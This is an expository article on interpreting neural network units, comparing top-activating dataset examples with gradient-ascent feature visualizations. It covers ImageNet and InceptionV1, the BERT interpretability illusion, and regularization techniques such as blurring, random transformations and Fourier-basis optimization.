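# Dataset examples and gradient-generated images for interpreting neural network units

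## Units and the two ways of picturing what they respond to

An artificial neural network is made of many small units, each of which turns many input numbers into one output number. In a network that classifies photographs, one unit may give a high output when the photograph contains a curve, another when it contains fur or the head of a dog. Units acquire these roles through training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. They usually do this by looking at pictures that produce a high output. They either search a collection of real photographs for such pictures or have a computer generate one from scratch, adjusting the image until the output is high.

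The approach comes from neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, traces it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. Artificial networks are much easier to study this way, because a researcher can run a million photographs through one, record every output, and calculate how a given output would change if any one pixel changed.

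### Neurons, channels and units

A neural network's units, also called neurons, are arranged in layers. Neurons in the first layer take in pixel values, and those in later layers take in the outputs of earlier neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and, in most image classifiers, outputs zero if the sum is negative. Its output for a given image is called its activation.

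Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. Neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, and they all respond to the same pattern, each in its own part of the image.

A unit can be a single neuron or a whole channel. For a channel, the activation is the average over all positions:

$$a_c(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{c,i,j}(x)$$

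Here $x$ is the image, $c$ the channel, $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the grid of positions, and $A_{c,i,j}(x)$ the activation of the neuron at row $i$ and column $j$. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "unit" in this sense. Other papers call the same thing a "feature map" or a "neuron".

The choice between neuron and channel affects which pictures rank highest. For example, a channel with a 14 × 14 grid has 196 neurons. A small object that drives one neuron to 98 and leaves the rest at zero gives the channel a mean activation of 0.5, while a texture that drives every neuron to 1 gives it a mean activation of 1. The texture therefore ranks higher for the channel, although the object ranks far higher for the neuron at the object's position.

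### ImageNet and InceptionV1

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that human workers have checked and sorted by what they show. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most interpretability work uses the smaller subset from the yearly ImageNet competition. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (fifty per class). The classes cover some subjects in more detail than others. They include 120 dog breeds, whereas an older benchmark had a single class for dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed in *Zoom In* that networks trained on these images end up with many neurons for dog features.

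Most of the studies use InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered in the 2014 competition and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It takes a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with learned weights. Most of these layers are in nine modules, which each run filters of several sizes side by side and stack their outputs. Researchers refer to the modules by names such as mixed3a and mixed4e, and usually treat each one as a layer. Mixed4a, for example, outputs a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, and the nine modules together output 5,488 channels.

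InceptionV1 is old and small by current standards. Later studies kept using it largely because earlier ones had, which makes their results easy to compare. But it also means that much of the evidence concerns one network and one set of photographs.

InceptionV1's later layers respond to more complex things than its early ones. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and Schubert, 2020) sorts all 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families. The first layer consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle. By the third layer, about a quarter of the channels respond to longer lines, and a few respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has channels for curves, small circles and triangles. The fifth, mixed3b, has channels for the boundaries of objects, the way fur parts, and very small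 heads. Later layers have channels for floppy ears, wheels and whole dog heads, and mixed4c has a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below.

These descriptions vary in quality, as the researchers who wrote them acknowledge. They had studied some of the channels at length and others for only a few minutes. Many units in mixed3b didn't fit a neat description. They seemed to be partway to detecting some animal body part but still responded to many other things.

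### Dataset examples and generated images

Researchers hardly need either kind of picture for the first layer. Its weights apply directly to pixels, so displaying a unit's weights as a small image shows the edge or stroke it responds to. The weights of deeper layers apply to the outputs of other neurons, and displaying them shows nothing recognizable. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) addressed this problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, where they considered both of the methods that have since become standard.

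The simpler way is to collect dataset examples, which are real inputs chosen from a dataset because they activate the unit strongly. Erhan's group described this method but didn't pursue it, because they saw no principled way to decide how many examples to keep or to work out what the examples had in common. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed how much the method could reveal in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer classifier on ImageNet, ran the validation images through it, and printed the image patches that produced the nine strongest activations (still a customary number) for each of a random selection of channels. In layer 2 the patches shared corners and edges, in layer 3 textures such as mesh, in layer 4 dog faces or birds' legs, and in layer 5 whole objects in varied poses. They credit Donahue and colleagues with showing such patches earlier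 the same year.

A generated image, by contrast, need not resemble anything in a dataset. The computer starts from random pixels and uses gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation while the network stays fixed. Researchers call this search activation maximization and the resulting image a feature visualization. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method on networks with three hidden layers, which they had trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They started the search from nine different random images for each unit and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They then fed each finished pattern back into the network and measured the other units' activations as well. For the most part, a pattern activated its own unit more than the others. These images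 were tiny and the networks were shallow. In larger classifiers, the same search tends to produce noise unless researchers constrain it.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that generated images separate what causes a unit to activate from the things that merely appear alongside it in photographs. In an example from Nguyen's survey, a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, but a viewer can't tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Olah and his coauthors also acknowledged that photographs are more varied and can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, as well as what activates it most. For several years, nobody measured whether generated images made the causes of activation clearer to human viewers.

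### How saliency maps differ

Saliency maps are easy to confuse with generated images because both rely on gradients. A saliency map marks the parts of one given image that mattered for one output of the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented both techniques. Generating an image for a class such as "dog" takes many small changes that follow the gradient, and the result is a new picture. A saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network and leaves the original photograph unchanged. It does not show what other photographs would score highly for "dog".

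Saliency maps also tend to show what affects the network's final decision, which may not depend on the same things as any single unit's response. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph of people and a dog and recorded the network's response at each position. The most active channel in layer 5 responded to the people's faces, but the classifier's score for the correct class depended on the dog.

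The two approaches work well together. Zeiler and Fergus printed a reconstruction beside each photograph patch, showing the structure in the patch that had produced the activation. The patches for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions indicated that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. Each reconstruction, like a saliency map, applies to a single photograph, but the conclusion about grass is based on all nine.

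### What makes an answer good

Both kinds of picture are used to describe what a unit responds to. However, they show only what activates the unit most strongly. The unit may also respond to other things, at say 70 percent of its maximum, that never appear in the pictures, so a description can fit every picture and still be wrong about the unit. Researchers have used three measures to check whether a description is accurate.

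A good account of what a unit responds to should predict which of two new images activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees a set of reference images for a unit, either photographs or generated images, and then two new photographs, only one of which activates the unit strongly. The participant has to pick that one, and guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers used photographs as the query images because people mostly want to understand how networks behave on natural inputs. A participant can succeed without knowing what causes the activation. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who believes it responds to dogs' heads will still pick the correct photograph nearly every time.

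To tell those two beliefs apart, one has to change an image and ask what the change will do. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that a person who understands what causes a unit's response should be able to predict the effect of such a change. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies, and covered a different part of each copy with a square. Participants had to choose which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who thinks the eye matters and someone who thinks the whole head matters will disagree about some of the pairs.

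The third measure concerns the label a person gives a unit after seeing the pictures, meaning a word or short description of what the unit responds to. The label should hold on inputs that weren't used to choose it. For example, an automated method that compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts had matched unit 372, an early unit of InceptionV1, to cats. Olah, Cammarata and Schubert concluded that it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. The label "cat" would be right about many photographs of cats, so a test on ordinary photographs might never expose the error, but a picture of a cat with its whiskers hidden would. Some units can't be described by a single label because they respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

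A picture can be useful without meeting any of these standards. In their catalogue, Olah, Cammarata and Schubert used generated images much as a programmer uses variable names, to replace an index number with something easier to remember. They did not claim that the image captured everything the unit does.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers now often study units other than single neurons or channels, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations through a wide middle layer, with a penalty that keeps most of the middle layer inactive for any one input. Each element of the middle layer is a feature, and features are more likely than neurons to correspond to a single recognizable thing. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every input, so researchers can picture what it responds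 to in the same two ways.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) interprets features of a vision model using the photographs that activate them most; for one feature, these share a white throat and black eyes. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) generated an image for a "golf ball" feature, starting from random noise that first developed into plain circles. For a "tower" feature that responds to both churches and old petrol pumps, Flovik used photographs. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed real and generated images side by side for features of a network trained on microscope images of nerve cells, some grown from the cells of people with Parkinson's disease. *ADAPT* (2026) applies the generative approach to language models, searching over text prompts instead of pixels.

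## Collecting dataset examples

To find the real inputs that activate a unit most strongly, a researcher needs only the trained network, a dataset and enough computing time to run every input through once. For an image classifier the procedure has six steps:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the network, after resizing and cropping it to the size the network takes.
2. Record the unit's activation for each image.
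3. Rank the images by activation.
4. Crop the highest-ranked images to the region that drives the response.
5. Remove near-duplicates.
6. Choose which of the remaining images to show.

Researchers usually collect examples for many units at once, because a single pass through the network produces every unit's activation. This takes a modest amount of compute, even for language models. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* describes a search through 4 million pieces of text for the ones that most strongly activate each neuron of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. The search kept the top 32 pieces for each of 458,752 neurons and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

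Small decisions in the first three steps affect the ranking. Borowski and colleagues searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, resized each one to 256 × 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224. That crop discards about 23 percent of the picture, so an object near the edge may be cut out. They also recorded activations before the network replaced negative values with zero, because afterward every image with only negative values would tie at zero and the one that activated the unit least could not be identified.

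The researcher crops an image to the responsive region by finding the position in the channel with the highest activation and cutting out the patch of the image that feeds it. Cropping helps most in early layers, where the patches are small. It works less well when images are ranked by the channel's average activation, since that ranking favors textures that cover the whole picture. The equivalent for text is a short excerpt. The Llama search kept 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the strongly activating token in the middle.

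A network usually gives near-duplicate images almost identical activations, so copies of one photograph rank next to each other and take places that different images could have had. Researchers can compare the top images and keep one from each group of copies. Borowski's group did not remove duplicates, and showed participants the whole 224 × 224 image instead of cropping to the region.

### How many images to show

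Showing only the top image is risky because a small change in the network can put a different image first. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the training example that most strongly activated each of several channels at eight points during training, and the picture sometimes changed abruptly for this reason.

The usual choice of nine images has little theory behind it. Participants in Borowski's pilot experiments preferred nine to four, and in the main experiments people tended to predict a unit's response better with nine than with one. Adding more images seems to help less, at least when all of them are the unit's top examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a study of automated descriptions for language model features, cites earlier evidence that using more than five to ten top examples brings little improvement. One method it tests keeps the 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 examples from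 them at random, which gives more variety for about the same amount of reading.

Borowski's group also chose images from beyond the top nine, partly so that different participants would see different images. They planned to take the top 200 images, divide them by rank into ten bins of 20, and give each participant one image from every bin, with nine as reference images and one as the query image. A coding error narrowed the pool to 110 images. Even the full 200 would have been only 0.4 percent of the dataset.

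Some researchers add the least activating images for contrast, and participants in the same study also tended to find these helpful. If the top nine photographs show dogs on grass and the bottom nine show cars on grass, the unit is probably not responding to the grass.

### How far down the ranking to look

The top nine images are 0.018 percent of a validation set of 50,000. About 500 images in that set have activations above the 99th percentile, and about 2,500 have activations above the 95th. Someone who has looked at only the top nine has therefore seen fewer than one in fifty of the images above the 99th percentile. In the much larger training set, about 12,800 images are above the 99th percentile.

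Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people who had seen a unit's most and least activating images could also predict its less extreme responses. Participants did the same task as in Borowski's study, with nine images of each kind for reference. When the query images also came from the extremes, participants were right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, with the same reference images but with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th.

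Some decline was to be expected, because the two query images differ less in activation when they are chosen further from the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the strongest images might form a separate group, which would have made the harder test unfair, but they found a single smooth distribution of activations. That doesn't rule out a change in what the unit responds to, since a unit could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another without leaving a gap in the activations.

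One remedy is to show examples from the whole range of activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert counted this among the main advantages of using a dataset. The 2023 experiment did not test whether such examples would have helped, but they would at least expose descriptions that are too broad. If a unit responds to dogs but to no other animal, the description "animal" still fits nine photographs of dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies that ask people to rate a description against the top inputs alone.

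Another reason to concentrate on strong activations is that the network may make little use of weak ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, so strongly negative activations mattered too. If the same held for an image classifier, the top 3 percent of the validation set would still be 1,500 images, and nine would be a very small sample.

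Researchers can also define a strong response by a cutoff, such as half of the unit's maximum, instead of a percentile. A percentile fixes the number of inputs, however strong they are, whereas a cutoff lets the number vary from unit to unit. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), suspects that percentiles are popular because they are easier to think about, and is wary of imposing one standard on every neuron. The choice affects how broad a neuron seems. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it seems broader if weak responses are included.

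Some image always ranks first, even for a unit that responds about equally to everything. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) identifies such units by comparing each activation with the unit's median, since their ratios are low. The exact cutoff for this ratio made little difference in a test on ResNet-50, where one measure of how well the resulting descriptions worked stayed between 85.6 and 86.3 percent as the cutoff varied from 4 to 12.

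### Which dataset to search

The training set is the obvious choice for finding out what a network has learned. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used it for this reason in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps the combinations of activations that occur in InceptionV1. They generally sampled a million activations, one from each image, but found that 100,000 were often enough. The validation set is faster to search and contains images that the network did not train on, but it has only fifty images per class, so it may contain few examples of anything unusual. Images from a particular application are better for finding out how a unit behaves in that application.

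The dataset limits which examples can turn up. If its birds nearly always appear on branches, more images from the same source may not help to tell a bird detector from a branch detector. Carter and colleagues noticed that InceptionV1 associated noodles with woks more than with frying pans, and suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks. If so, the top images for a noodle detector would mostly contain woks as well.

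A unit may also respond to several different-looking kinds of input, called facets, and the top few images may show only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. If lions activate such a unit slightly more, all nine top images could be of lions, since the validation set has fifty photographs of them.

Collecting examples can only find inputs that are already in the dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this as a reason to generate images instead. Even a very large dataset may not contain the inputs that activate a unit most. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model, given short descriptions of neurons, could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

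### The BERT illusion

A dataset can also suggest a clear and convincing description that another dataset contradicts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this in BERT, a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and the number there as its activation. They then looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in four datasets:

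- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a record contract. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set had an obvious theme, so a researcher who had searched only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responded to that theme.

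To find out how common this was, the researchers asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with random weights), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

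| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average may be based on only a few neurons, because the 25 sets are spread over all four datasets. The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of 768 numbers, had a common theme as often as those for neurons did. Such a mixture is unlikely to represent a single concept, so a theme among the top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron in this layer represents that theme.

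Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. One is that the datasets differ so much that a simple classifier could usually tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from. A neuron's top sentences often differed between datasets in how strongly they activated it, as well as in subject. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. Merging the two datasets would then have produced a top ten from the first dataset alone, hiding the pattern in the second.

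Another cause is that BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers. Sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. The researchers measured how closely the similarities among the top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbors. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are far below the maximum of 1, so this may be only part of the explanation.

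The third cause was the annotators. They found patterns in some of the random sets, and some saw patterns much more readily than others, with one annotator finding 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also ranked highly for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions, and even when they removed the most atypical 10 percent.

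Some of what the neurons responded to did carry over between datasets. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether any of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9 percent in all four, still far more than chance would produce. The tokens that most often showed such a trend were mainly everyday words such as "can" and "is". These trends appear only across the full range of activations, so they would be hard to notice in a list of ten top sentences.

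### Later work on language models

The researchers advised others to test every interpretation on several datasets, and *Neuron to Graph* (2023) repeated the warning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applied a version of this advice to the Pile, a collection of text that combines many smaller datasets. It counted how many of these datasets each neuron's strongest examples came from, and found at least two for every neuron. This check would catch a neuron whose top examples all came from one dataset. The neurons were also easier cases than BERT's, since each was associated with predicting a particular token.

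Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, write that the BERT result has become one of the standard arguments against studying individual neurons. They responded by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An existing description of what activates this neuron did not mention the name. Examining a neuron's output offers another way to understand it, but descriptions based on top examples remain just as dependent on the dataset.

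The BERT study may also be weaker evidence about these neurons than its reputation suggests, because its "neurons" were positions in the list of numbers that a layer passes on, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied units inside a layer, each with its own nonlinear response. The choice of text still matters for the newer work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name testingthewaters asked which documents the results of Tigges and colleagues came from, and proposed searching stranger material as well, including gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to cause odd behavior, and invented patterns that a model could learn only from the prompt itself.

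## Generating images by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent can produce images that are not in any dataset, but this freedom also causes its main difficulty. A network accepts any grid of numbers as an image, and many of the grids that activate a unit most strongly look like noise to a person. Much of the research on generated images has therefore been about which constraints to add.

### The objective and the update

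The search looks for the image $x^*$ with the highest activation after subtracting a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation. $R(x)$ is a regularizer, a number that is large for the kinds of image the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The computer starts from random pixels and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current image through the network to get the unit's activation.
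2. Work backward through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would change with each pixel.
3. Subtract $\lambda$ times the gradient of the penalty.
4. Change each pixel by a small multiple of the result.

With a step size of $\eta$, one round is:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\left(\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

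Nguyen and colleagues point out that training a network involves a similar calculation but changes the weights instead of the image. The search ends after a set number of steps or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

### An example with three pixels

Suppose an image has only three pixels, with values measured from middle gray, so that a negative number means a dark pixel. A unit with weights (3, −1, 0) has the activation

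$$a(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$$

It responds to a bright first pixel next to a dark second one, and the third pixel has no effect. Without a penalty there is no best image, because doubling every pixel value doubles the activation. Suppose the researcher therefore penalizes the sum of the squared pixel values, $\lVert x \rVert^2$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The objective becomes

$$3x_1 - x_2 - 0.5\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)$$

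Its derivatives with respect to the three pixels are $3 - x_1$, $-1 - x_2$ and $-x_3$. All three are zero at (3, −1, 0), where the activation is 9 + 1 = 10. Gradient ascent gets there quickly from a random start with a step size of 0.5:

| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.35 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 7.75 |
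| 3 | 2.675 | −0.85 | 0.1 | 8.875 |
| 10 | 2.997 | −0.999 | 0.001 | 9.991 |

The third pixel doesn't affect the activation, so it could have any value in the best real photograph. For example, the photograph (2.8, −0.9, 2.5) has an activation of 9.3, and would have the same activation if its third pixel were black. If bright first pixels usually come with bright third pixels in the dataset, the top nine photographs will probably all have a bright third pixel, and a viewer could easily conclude that it affects the activation. In the generated image, the third pixel is plain gray. The main promise of generated images is that they can leave out features that occur alongside the cause of the response but don't contribute to it.

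However, it was the penalty that cleared the third pixel. The activation does not depend on that pixel, so without a penalty the pixel would have kept its random starting value of 0.8. The penalty also affects the other two pixels. If the researcher had instead limited every pixel to values from −3 to 3, the best image would have been (3, −3, anything), and the second pixel would have looked as important as the first.

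For real units in a deep network, unlike this one, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at an image that is better than its close neighbors but far from the best. The result can then depend on the starting image.

### Choosing what to maximize

The same procedure works for any number the network computes. For a single neuron, the search only needs to place a pattern in that neuron's part of the image. A channel's activation is an average over all positions, so repeating the pattern across the whole image increases it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used channels for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*.

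A classifier computes a score called a logit for each output class, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A search can raise the probability of "dog" by removing evidence for other classes, without adding much that looks like a dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximizing the logit, although they mention that the reason may just be that probabilities are harder to optimize.

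An image that strongly activates one unit may activate others just as strongly. Nguyen's group gives the example of an image made for "hartebeest", which is likely to activate "impala" too because the two antelopes are similar. Researchers can subtract the other units' activations from the objective, but the image then shows what distinguishes the unit from the others and may leave out what they all respond to.

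### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

Without a regularizer, the search usually produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune maximized the probabilities of 20 classes directly. The network quickly became more than 99.99 percent confident in images that no person could recognize. The probabilities were already close to their maximum, so running the search for longer would not have made the images recognizable.

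These patterns are mostly high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. This is partly because networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, so their filters move two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. As it moves across a 16 × 16 image, the filter multiplies each pixel by exactly one of these weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for one pixel in every 2 × 2 block and 1 for the other three. Gradient ascent would add this grid to the image at every step, whatever the image showed.

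Max-pooling, another way of shrinking the image, has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient reaches only that value's position. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the block. In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the gradients at each layer of ResNet-50 and found that their high-frequency content rose sharply at the max-pooling layers. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so training can't be the source of this part of the noise. The trend clearly changed when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling.

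Training seems to affect the rest of the noise. Networks can respond strongly to faint patterns that people barely notice, which is also why attackers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it slightly. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the noise appears less often in networks trained to resist such attacks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that they did not fully understand where the noise patterns came from.

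Changing pixels one by one also makes it hard to produce a coherent object. An image made for "bell pepper" often contains shiny green fragments scattered across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local details of peppers, or that adding another fragment may raise the activation more easily than assembling a whole pepper.

### Frequency penalties

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

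$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big)$$

Noise has a higher total variation than a smooth surface. Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect as penalizing total variation. A blur shrinks higher-frequency waves in the image more, so it acts like a penalty that increases with frequency. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.3 pixels after each step. In other runs, it multiplied the whole image by a number slightly below 1, which amounts to penalizing the squared pixel values, as in the three-pixel example.

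Edges and fine textures are high-frequency too, so these methods weaken them along with the noise, which can make the image misleading. For the three-pixel unit, suppose the researcher adds the squared differences between neighboring pixels, $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2$, to the earlier penalty and keeps $\lambda$ at 0.5. The best image is then (1.625, 0.25, 0.125). The second pixel is now slightly bright, although the unit responds more when that pixel is dark, and the edge that the unit detects has become a gentle fade. A bilateral filter reduces this problem in real images by averaging only neighbors of similar brightness, which preserves strong edges.

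### Random transformations

Another remedy is to move the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit when moved keep growing. Shifting a checkerboard of single pixels by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so its contributions at different shifts tend to cancel out, whereas a dog's head is still recognizable a few pixels to the left.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the following transformations in this order at every step:

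1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

Each image took 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Even small movements of the image help a great deal, and they don't blur legitimate edges as a frequency penalty does. But they favor patterns that a unit recognizes at several angles and sizes, so strong rotations could hide that a unit responds only to lines at one exact angle.

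### Optimizing in the Fourier basis

The 2017 recipe also changes the variables that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. Instead of changing pixels, the search can change the amounts of the waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot s)$$

Here $z$ contains the amount of each wave, $s$ scales each amount according to the wave's frequency, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in natural photographs, so the scaling makes a step of a given size change broad shapes more than fine detail.

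The recipe treats color similarly. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set and used them to define three uncorrelated color variables.

Both changes alter the route the search takes, and therefore which of many good images it reaches first. In principle, they don't affect which image has the highest activation, since the search can still reach every image. Mathematicians call this preconditioning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Images made without it kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests it mainly saves time. But it also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off every other regularizer.

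Researchers still use the parts of this recipe in various combinations. To generate images of features in a network trained on nerve cells, Park and colleagues searched in the Fourier basis with two light penalties, one on the sizes of the waves and one that encouraged dark backgrounds. Flovik searched over pixels, penalized total variation and large pixel values, and applied random transformations at each step.

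### Learned priors

Penalties and transformations improve an image's local appearance but don't ensure that it shows a plausible scene. A learned prior is a model of what real images look like, trained on real images. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes one such method, in which they first trained a generator network to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. They then ran gradient ascent on the code $h$ and left the pixels to the generator $G$:

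$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big[a(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)\big]$$

This search covers only images that the generator can produce, so the results have natural colors and whole objects. They also resembled the nine real photographs that activated each unit most strongly, so it is unclear how much they add to a dataset search.

A learned prior can bring back the correlations that generation was supposed to remove. Suppose a generator for three-pixel images has learned from photographs in which the first and third pixels are always equal. With the original penalty, the best image it can produce is (1.5, −1, 1.5). The third pixel is bright again, and a viewer can't tell from the image that the generator caused this. Bladon and Bent (2026) avoided learned priors for this reason when they studied a brain model in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. If the image generated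 for a region showed a face, they wanted to know that the face didn't come from a generator that had learned to draw faces.

Text-to-image models are the newest kind of learned prior. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search over written prompts. A text-to-image model draws a picture from the prompt, the classifier scores the picture for the target class, and a language model revises the prompt based on how the score changed. The search doesn't need the classifier's weights or gradients, so it also works on models available only as an online service. The pictures can contain only what the text-to-image model can draw.

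### From no constraints to dataset search

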